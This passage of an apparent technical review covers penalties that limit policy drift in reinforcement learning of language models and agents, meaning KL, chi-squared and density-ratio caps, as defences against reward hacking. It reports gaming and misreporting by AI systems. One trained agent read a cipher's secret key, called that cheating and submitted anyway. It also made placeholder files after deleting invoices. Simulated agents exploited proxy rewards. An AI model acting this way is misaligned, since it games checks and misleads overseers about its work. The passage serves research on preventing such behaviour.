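| Total variation 0.5 | bounded | 50% | no limit | no limit |
| KL 0.69 nats | light-tailed | 4.2% | 1.18 | no limit |
| Chi-squared 1 | finite variance | 0.003% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Density ratio 2 | finite mean | two in a billion | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Total variation does worst because it doesn't account for how rare a response was. Under a limit of d, the policy with the highest proxy reward moves probability d from the lowest-scoring responses to the single highest-scoring one. In the earlier example with one false sentence in a million, a limit of 0.01 would make the policy produce the false sentence 1 percent of the time. Cohen's team rejected total variation for a similar reason. A total variation limit gives a useful guarantee only when the error has a known range w. The average error can then rise by at most d · w.

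### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

The chi-squared divergence equals the average of π/π₀ over the trained policy's responses, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A response that has become a million times more likely therefore counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average.

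The limit on the average error follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Let m be the mean error under the reference policy. Because the probabilities of each policy sum to one, subtracting m changes nothing, and

E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] = Σ [√π₀ · (X − m)] · [(π − π₀)/√π₀]

The squares of the first bracket sum to the variance of X under the reference policy. The squares of the second sum to χ². So

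|E_π[X] − E_π₀[X]| ≤ √(Var(X) · χ²)

The proof doesn't assume light tails or independence between error and quality. It needs only a finite variance.

In the power-law example, one policy gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats by raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent. Its chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or 100,000. The policy with a threshold of a million gained the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is 100 million. For the same gain, moving further into the tail lowers the KL divergence and raises the chi-squared divergence. Because the power-law error has a variance of 0.75, any policy that gains 15 points must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75, or 300.

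The bound fails when the variance is infinite. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. Raising the chance of an error above a million from one in a billion to one in 100,000 adds 30 points to the mean but produces a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. With a higher threshold, the same 30-point increase requires even less divergence, as it did with KL.

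Limiting chi-squared divergence also makes a reward model's test error a better guide to its error under a new policy. The earlier automated judge overrated bad responses that had a total probability of 1/10,000, and its mean squared error was 0.0004. The same inequality limits its average error under the new policy to √((1 + χ²) · 0.0004), which is 0.03 points when χ² is 1. A KL limit of 0.69 nats would let the policy give those bad responses 11 percent of the time, which would raise the average error to 0.23 points.

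### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this inequality to derive a guarantee about true utility. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward, measured on the reference policy's behavior. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

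One example from Laidlaw's team is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with short commutes in ordinary traffic. When the team trained the cars on speed alone, the cars learned to block a highway on-ramp. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway moved freely, but cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

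To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results u and v. The difference u − r·v has variance 1 − r². By the inequality above, a policy can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Rearranging gives

gain in v ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in u − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

In the earlier example, the policy keeps the better-scoring half of responses. If the scores are normally distributed, u rises by 0.80. True utility must then rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations if r = 0.8, but could fall by up to 0.21 if r = 0.45.

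The guarantee holds even in the earlier case where the KL penalty failed. In that case, the reward model is accurate except on the worst responses, which it scores at twice the size of their harm, and the correlation is 0.94. The table shows the results for the policy with the highest proxy reward at each chi-squared budget.

| Chi-squared budget | Guaranteed change in true utility | Actual change | Responses with V below −3 |
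|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.9 | 1% |
| 10 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 7% |
| 50 | +0.7 | +1.2 | 21% |
| 150 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 41% |

KL divergence is never more than ln(1 + χ²), so the policy with a chi-squared budget of 10 has drifted at most 2.4 nats. The KL penalty at β = 1 allowed almost the same drift, 2.5 nats, and true utility fell by 0.9. Overoptimization still happens with a chi-squared limit, but here the guarantee falls along with true utility. A developer who knew r could choose the budget with the highest guarantee.

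The hard part is measuring r accurately. If a test sample included none of the overrated responses, the measured correlation would be 1, and the developer would conclude that no limit was necessary.

A second problem is that the guarantee covers only a little drift. Because KL can't exceed ln(1 + χ²), a policy that has drifted 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,025. Even with a correlation of 0.99, its proxy reward would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the guarantee became positive. Many training runs drift this far over a whole response, so the theorem isn't useful for them unless developers optimize much less.

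Laidlaw and colleagues don't claim that training will improve true utility. They prove that for any r there are cases in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet no policy makes the guarantee positive. But training that fully maximizes the penalized objective won't end below the reference policy in true utility, because keeping the reference policy guarantees a change of zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that their method trains against one fixed proxy and lacks strong guarantees for the wider class of proxies with the same correlation. It proposes training the policy to do well under the worst proxy in that class.

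### Learning from preferences with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared divergence to training on a fixed set of preference pairs. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov's team proposed, which treats β · ln(π/π₀) as a response's reward. Huang's team adds the ratio itself:

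implied reward = β · ( π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀) )

Under DPO, a response that becomes 100 times likelier has an implied reward 4.6β points above that of a response whose probability hasn't changed. Under the new formula, the gap is about 104β points. If true rewards span a range R, the best policy under the new penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times likelier. With a KL penalty, the factor can reach e^(R/β).

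Their paper includes an example with only a few kinds of response. The reference policy gives a decent answer half the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 0.5. One answer in 2,000 is worthless, but the reward model scores it 1 because the training data never covered it. Everything else scores 0. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the trained policy gives the worthless answer 96 percent of the time. With the new penalty, it does so 0.5 percent of the time. Raising β to 0.15 would also reduce the KL penalty's figure, to 2.6 percent.

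According to the main theorem, the number of preference pairs needed to do nearly as well as a comparison policy grows in proportion to that policy's 1 + χ². For methods like DPO, it grows with the largest such value among all candidate policies, including ones nobody wants. The theorem assumes that people choose between responses according to the standard formula for preferences, and that the candidate policies include the optimal one. Under those assumptions, the reward model is wrong only because it was trained on too few comparisons. If labelers share a bias, such as the preference for copied sentences in the summaries from Ziegler's team, more data won't remove it, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

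Huang's team tested the method on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, a small model. GPT-4o judged how often the results beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, new penalty | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

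At their best settings the two methods were practically equal, but bad settings did much less damage with the new penalty. This is partly because the same β gives a stronger penalty in the new formula, and Huang and colleagues found that it kept the policy much closer to the reference policy in KL terms too. Tolerance of a poor β is still useful, because developers rarely know the best one.

### Capping the density ratio

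A density-ratio cap of k forbids the policy from making any response more than k times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If h(y) ≥ 0 is the harm that response y does, then

Σ π(y)·h(y) ≤ k · Σ π₀(y)·h(y)

so the expected harm can grow at most k-fold. The harm can be heavy-tailed, dependent on the reward and completely unknown to the developers, as long as its average under the reference policy is finite. A cap on single responses also covers any set of them. If a harmful answer has a billion possible phrasings, their total probability still can't grow by more than a factor of k.

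Jessica Taylor proposed a direct way to apply such a cap in 2016. Her "quantilizer" ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q. Each action in that share becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. A quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent could raise the chance of a one-in-a-billion disaster to at most one in 10 million. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.6 nats, and a policy limited only by a KL budget of that size could cause the disaster 25 percent of the time.

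Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it makes any response at most n times as likely as in a single draw. This is because it can output a response only if one of the n draws produces it. Developers can apply the cap without retraining the model or estimating β, but they must generate n samples for every answer, which takes a lot of compute as n grows. Like the quantilizer, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so overrating a response by a million points has the same effect as overrating it by one point if both errors give it the same rank.

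Neither method guarantees any benefit. Suppose 99 percent of responses are useful, and the reward model gives its highest scores to the useless 1 percent. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent then produces only useless responses. This stays within the cap, because the share of useless responses has risen from 1 percent to 100 percent, exactly a hundredfold. Kwa's team also shows, in Theorem 5, that heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of strict selection.

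The cap also limits how capable the policy can become. Selecting a solution that appears once in 10³⁰ responses would require k = 10³⁰, which would make the guarantee about harm worthless. With a cap of 100, the method can find only answers the reference policy already gives fairly often.

For an agent, the cap has to apply to the whole episode. If an agent may double the probability of an action at each of 30 steps, it can make some sequences of actions a billion times as likely. A cap also doesn't correct dangerous behavior in the reference policy. If an imitator does something dangerous 0.5 percent of the time, a policy with a cap of 100 could do it half the time, even if the person being imitated never would. Using the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy would fix this, as long as its shortlist included the correct hypothesis.

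### Limiting the states an agent reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. Suppose that at every step the reference policy has a one in 100,000 chance of entering a bad state that it can't leave, and training raises this to one in 10,000. After 10,000 steps, the trained policy has a 63 percent chance of being in the bad state, compared with 9.5 percent for the reference policy, although the KL divergence between their actions averages less than 0.0001 nats per step.

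Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. At any one moment, a policy trained on the proxy gave only slightly smaller doses than the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.

They therefore recommend limiting the divergence between occupancy measures, the shares of time each policy spends in each state and taking each action. For a chatbot that gives one reply to a prompt, this is the same as limiting the divergence between responses, but for longer tasks the two can be quite different. Laidlaw's team proves that no penalty on the time-averaged divergence between action distributions can ensure that true utility doesn't fall, whichever common divergence it uses and however developers scale it. The proof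 uses an environment much like the one above, in which a policy doubles its small chance of moving to a state that the proxy wrongly prefers.

That result depends on averaging over time. If developers instead add up the KL divergence over the whole episode, the total limits how far the distribution of states the agent visits can diverge from the reference policy's. The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel out of the log-ratio. The sum therefore equals the divergence between the policies' distributions over entire histories, and the divergence between their distributions over states can't be larger. In the example above, the total is 0.89 nats, which no longer looks negligible.

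Occupancy is harder to measure than actions because nobody has a formula for how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw's team trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and used its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancies. They compared the penalties in four simulated environments and on a language model, with five runs per setting. For the language model, they used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, as Gao's team did. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

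| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

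Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy, often disastrously. In the glucose task, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy accounted for nearly all the improvement, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The choice of divergence mattered most in the tomato task, a small grid in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. With the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, less than the spread between KL runs. When the penalty applied to states alone, KL did better than chi-squared on the pandemic task.

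Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers don't have in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which is probably the more useful result.

Switching to occupancy doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that their results also apply to KL divergence between occupancy measures. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over states, an agent that can control which states it visits can spend one step in 100,000 in an enormously overrated state while adding 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. Occupancy also gives little weight to brief events, so an irreversible action in one step out of a million barely changes it, unless the description of later states includes the damage.

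### Bounded and clipped rewards

Developers can keep the KL penalty unchanged and bound the reward, as Hubinger's group recommended. With rewards from 0 to 1, the bound and the penalty together act as a cap of e^(1/β) on the density ratio. The chi-squared penalty from Huang's team gives much lower caps at the same β.

| β | Cap with a KL penalty | Cap with the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
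| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 101 |
| 0.001 | 10⁴³⁴ | 1,001 |

At β = 0.1, a KL penalty would keep the probability of a one-in-a-billion response below about one in 45,000. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty sets no real limit, but a chi-squared penalty would still keep the probability below about one in a million. These caps hold for any error in the scores because the only feature of the scores they depend on is their range.

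Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that bounding a reward can introduce errors. Their example is a stock-trading agent. Trading profits are heavy-tailed, and clipping the agent's reward removes its incentive to make very large gains larger or very large losses smaller.

Suppose the clip limits each day's reward to between −$1,000 and $1,000. One strategy earns a steady $900 a day. Another earns $1,000 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $10 million on the remaining day. The second strategy loses about $9,000 a day on average. But the clip removes the heavy tail from the reward and not from the true utility, so the second strategy's clipped reward averages $998 a day and training favors it.

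Clipping does less damage when the exact size of the score never mattered. Kwa and colleagues mention Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. For language models, the damage depends on whether very high scores from the reward model reflect very good responses. If those scores are mostly mistakes, as in the example with the false sentence, clipping loses little. Clipping would not help with the earlier example of a convincing but disastrous plan.

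### Penalizing only doubtful responses

All these limits treat accurate and inaccurate rewards alike, so they also slow real improvement. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. The paper studies text-to-image models, where training on a narrow reward, such as whether the image contains legible words, can produce noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

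Their method gives each image an uncertainty score by comparing it with the others in its batch. The score is the share of those images that it beats on the training reward, minus the average share that it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95 percent of the batch on the training reward, but only 30 and 40 percent on the other two, scores 0.6. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest scores. He and colleagues report that penalizing about 10 percent of images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

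This approach assumes that errors show up as disagreement between reward models. An image that all three overrate would escape the penalty, while an ordinary KL penalty would at least discourage it if the reference policy rarely produced it. Reward models trained on similar human ratings could easily share such errors.

Like Ackermann's team, He's team replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the trained one, so total drift has no fixed limit. Even if a policy could make an image at most 100 times as likely as under its current reference policy, five replacements would be enough to make an image ten billion times as likely as under the original one.

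## The penalty in actual training runs

Reinforcement learning samples responses and scores them, so it can reach a policy only if training on those samples leads to it. This limits how far the heavy-tail theorems apply to real runs. Many developers have stopped penalizing distance from the reference policy, and their results give some idea of how far the policy drifts without a penalty.

### Huge rewards have to be sampled

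The policies behind catastrophic Goodhart copy the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally give a hugely overrated response. Kwa's team first wrote that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by its behavior. A reader objected online that training would have to sample some of those responses to learn them. If a handful of responses score highly enough to change the policy, their scores should stand out, even if people read only a small fraction of the text. Kwa called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

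Real training runs generate few responses compared with the number needed to find one as rare as those in the proofs. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe for training agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The recipe uses 500 updates with 256 responses each, or 128,000 in total. If the reference policy gives some response once in a billion times and training doesn't change that probability, the response has about a one in 8,000 chance of appearing during the run.

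Some algorithms also remove the effect of an outlier's size. Standard GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so if one response in a group of eight outscores seven equal ones, it ends up about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, whether it leads by one point or a million. The proofs depend on an enormous score making up for its rarity, and this scaling prevents that. But TMax and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for training a model on advanced science and math problems, only subtract the average. With an unbounded reward, a huge score could dominate the direction of their updates, though TMax caps the size of each update.

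The reader could think of one exception but considered it much more speculative. A model that had learned to maximize its reward signal, whatever that was, might figure out how the reward works and produce an enormous score without ever having sampled one in training. Kwa was mainly concerned about future training methods of roughly this kind. They might optimize so well that the model pursues the reward even in situations it never encountered in training. They might also be opaque. For example, if an agent learned from situations it simulated internally, developers would have no list of scores to check for outliers. Kwa had no particular sense that the field was moving in that direction.

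For today's methods, the objection seems right about rare and enormous errors. It doesn't help with modest errors that training finds easily. When the language model judge in Ackermann's experiment gave high marks to made-up formatting tags, none of its scores exceeded 5, and a log of the scores would have looked like progress. Kwa thinks most measures work only because people notice when a measure stops tracking the goal and then improve it. Developers need some check on quality besides the reward to notice this.

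The low-divergence policies are also only one family among many, and the power-law example suggests why Kwa's team expects reward and divergence to grow together instead. At β = 0.1, a policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gains 15 points on average and incurs almost no penalty. A policy that always scores above a million drifts 41 nats from the reference model and incurs a 4.1-point penalty, but its average score is 1.5 million. The second policy scores far higher on the penalized objective, and its drift would be easy to notice because developers watch the KL curve during training. Lambert says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

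### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly near its starting point even when nothing in the objective requires it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Their reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on the new task and, to see what they had forgotten, on unrelated tasks. They compared the models that had the best combinations of the two scores.

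The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved on the new task. The fine-tuned models lost more of those abilities the more they improved, with the sharpest losses in math.

The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the network's parameters had changed accounted for 58 percent or less. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent.

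To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses caused less drift than the two that trained on fixed answers from elsewhere. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference. Training on a model's own responses can only reinforce things it already says with some probability, while fixed answers can pull it toward text it would hardly ever write. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

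Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a result about policy gradient, the basic method of making sampled responses more likely in proportion to their reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then under ideal conditions training ends at the always-successful policy closest to the starting one. This is the reference policy with its failures removed and the probabilities of all other responses scaled up in proportion. The tilted distribution approaches the same policy as β goes to zero, so in this case training without a penalty ends at the same policy as training with a vanishingly small one. If the reference policy succeeds 20 percent of the time, the divergence is 1.6 nats and no response becomes more than five times as likely.

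The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally belong to it. Its restriction to rewards of 0 or 1 matters even more. In their analysis, each round of training moves the policy toward a target in which each response's probability is proportional to its current probability times its reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, further rounds change nothing once the policy reaches the target. But if the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and each round reaches its target, the average score rises from 1.5 to 2 after one round and becomes infinite after two, at a divergence of only 0.9 nats from the starting policy. A real run would never sample the responses this requires, but that means the policy is protected by limited sampling rather than by staying close to the reference model.

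Even with rewards of 0 and 1, a policy can stay close to the old one on average while a rare behavior becomes much more common. The divergence that best predicted forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the one in the penalty. It averages over the old policy's responses, so new behavior barely changes it. If something that happened once in a billion responses now happens once in a hundred, this divergence is only 0.01 nats, while the one in the penalty is 0.15 nats. Benchmark scores can also miss such a change, because a behavior that appears in one response in a hundred can lower a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

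The tendency to stay close does not prevent reward hacking either. Ackermann's judge experiment also used reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, but without a penalty the larger model's accuracy collapsed. Shenfeld's experiments based rewards on comparing answers with known solutions or checking whether the robot had succeeded, so the rewards had few errors for training to exploit.

Longer runs without a penalty don't necessarily keep drifting away from the reference policy. Lambert shows one such run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on checkable answers for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the divergence from the reference policy rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models. They also didn't study training on samples from slightly outdated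 versions of the policy, which TMax and many other agent recipes do to save time.

### Recipes without the penalty

According to Lambert, the penalty for leaving the reference policy is disappearing from recipes for training agents. He reports that the developers of GLM-5, a large language model released in 2026, removed it to speed up learning. He also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 Kimi paper as an example of keeping the penalty for stability. The two accounts conflict unless that paper describes a model earlier than K2.

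Smaller projects have made the same choice. Ivison and colleagues set β to zero, as does *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for command-line agents. Its appendix derives the tilted distribution but notes that the result applies to the KL-penalized objective, not the one used in training. *Aryabhata 2* dropped the penalty because its two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the trained model and a reference model.

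Others still use it. *Active-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to design molecules, penalizes divergence from a frozen reference model in the usual way.

All these recipes come from developers who publish their methods, so they aren't evidence of whether developers of closed models use a penalty, how large it is, or how far their models drift during training.

Lambert, a co-author of the TMax paper, says the team tested a small penalty. It made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe. In a collapse, the training reward breaks down partway through a run, whereas in overoptimization the proxy reward keeps rising. Ivison and colleagues write that their runs often collapsed after 300 steps and that, to their surprise, more reliable infrastructure for running the agents' commands could be enough to let a run continue smoothly to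 1,000 steps.

Much of this instability comes from a mismatch between two versions of the policy. One program generates the responses and another updates the model, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The difference grows when the responses come from an older version of the model. Lambert says problems in TMax increased when the agent took more than 10 turns and were absent below 5. He thinks developers of such agents now have more trouble with drift from the sampling policy, which generated the responses, than with drift from the reference policy.

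TMax therefore limits how far each token's probability can move from its value under the sampling policy. *CoTrace* (2026), a later project that uses the same training code, describes the rule. If the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1, training skips any update that would widen the gap but still applies those that narrow it. For example, if the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 30 percent, training stops raising that probability once it passes 40 percent.

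This rule suits its purpose, because ratios between very small probabilities are noisy and can make training unstable. But like any limit on total variation, it is a weak safeguard against rare behavior. A token's probability could rise from one in a million to nearly 10 percent, an almost 100,000-fold increase, without triggering it. The sampling policy also changes during training, so the rule doesn't limit how far the model can end up from where it started.

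A KL penalty can serve the same purpose if it measures distance from the sampling policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one with β = 0.04 in experiments that train models from scratch. When rewards came only at the end of a task, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse, and its error rose during training.

### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert's other reason for the change is that verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer or running tests, are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. A pass-or-fail reward can't be heavy-tailed, and an accurate checker leaves little error for a penalty to limit.

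The checkers are often far from accurate, though. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for flaws in the 14,601 tasks they had generated for TMax. It classified 76 percent as having a checker too weak to test the result fully. In another 11 percent, it found that the agent could find the answer or the tests in the files it was given. Only 8 percent had no apparent problem. These classifications come from one model, but the 9-billion-parameter model did better after training on the repaired tasks, solving 65.6 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 59.8 percent after training on the original set. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs probably made the model less reliant on shortcuts.

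The final model still cheated sometimes. In a light check of its work on a benchmark, the team found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the cipher's code. It described this as cheating in its written reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process, then made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The benchmark's checkers scored both attempts zero, but a weak checker in training might have rewarded them.

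Errors like these are bounded but depend on quality, so a KL penalty could still help. Suppose the reference policy solves a task honestly 20 percent of the time and cheats in a way the checker accepts 0.1 percent of the time. The policy closest to the reference that always passes cheats in 0.5 percent of its responses. A policy that always cheats also always passes, but it is farther from the reference and so receives a larger penalty.

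| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Reward with no penalty | Reward minus penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats 0.5% of the time | 1.6 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Always cheats | 6.9 | 1 | 0.65 |

Lambert gives 0.05 as the current penalty strength in the open-source library that TMax builds on. At that strength, the objective clearly favors the mostly honest policy. With a bounded reward, any positive β limits how much likelier a response can become. Without a penalty, that limit disappears and the two policies are equally good, so whether the model learns to cheat depends on how training proceeds. Shenfeld's theorem predicts that training will reach the mostly honest policy under ideal conditions, but cheating may be easier to learn than solving the task.

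Ivison and colleagues have released the responses from training their 9-billion-parameter model, along with the probabilities it gave them. The starting model is also public, so anyone could calculate how far the policy drifted from it without a penalty and check whether the responses that became much more likely were honest solutions.

### Replacing the reference policy during training

A compromise between a fixed reference policy and none is to replace it at intervals with the current policy, as He's and Ackermann's teams do. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is π₁, the reference policy tilted by exp(U/β). The second round tilts π₁ by the same factor:

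π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(U/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2U/β)

After k rounds the exponent is kU/β, the same as in a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier example of the polite and rude responses, one round at β = 0.5 makes the rude response 6.9 percent likely. Five rounds make it 99.6 percent likely, the same as one round at β = 0.1.

Ackermann and colleagues compared this method with a fixed reference policy. The table shows how often the policy's output beat a reference text.

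| Task | Model | Fixed reference policy | Replaced at intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

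Replacing the reference policy helped a lot for three of the four models trained on summaries. A smaller β also weakens the penalty, but in the Pythia 1B experiment no fixed β did as well, so a weaker penalty alone shouldn't explain the gain. The path training takes can therefore affect true utility even when the theoretical optimum is the same.

The team's explanation is that the method leads training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. They expect the reward model to be more accurate there, because sharp peaks in the reward often come from its mistakes. In the Pythia 1B run, the reward rose quickly after each replacement and then leveled off. As training continued, the peak became flatter and the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs fell.

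On instruction following, replacing the reference policy during training worked slightly better than keeping it fixed for the smallest model, but worse for the other two. Ackermann and colleagues got more consistent gains by dropping the KL penalty and penalizing steep changes in reward directly. This raised the 3B model's win rate on instruction following to 59.2 percent. In the math experiment where a judge's errors had ruined the unpenalized 1.5B model, accuracy reached 67.8 percent with this method, compared with 55.5 percent under a KL penalty. They warn that the method could fail if a reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region, because a mistaken reward there would look as trustworthy as a correct one.
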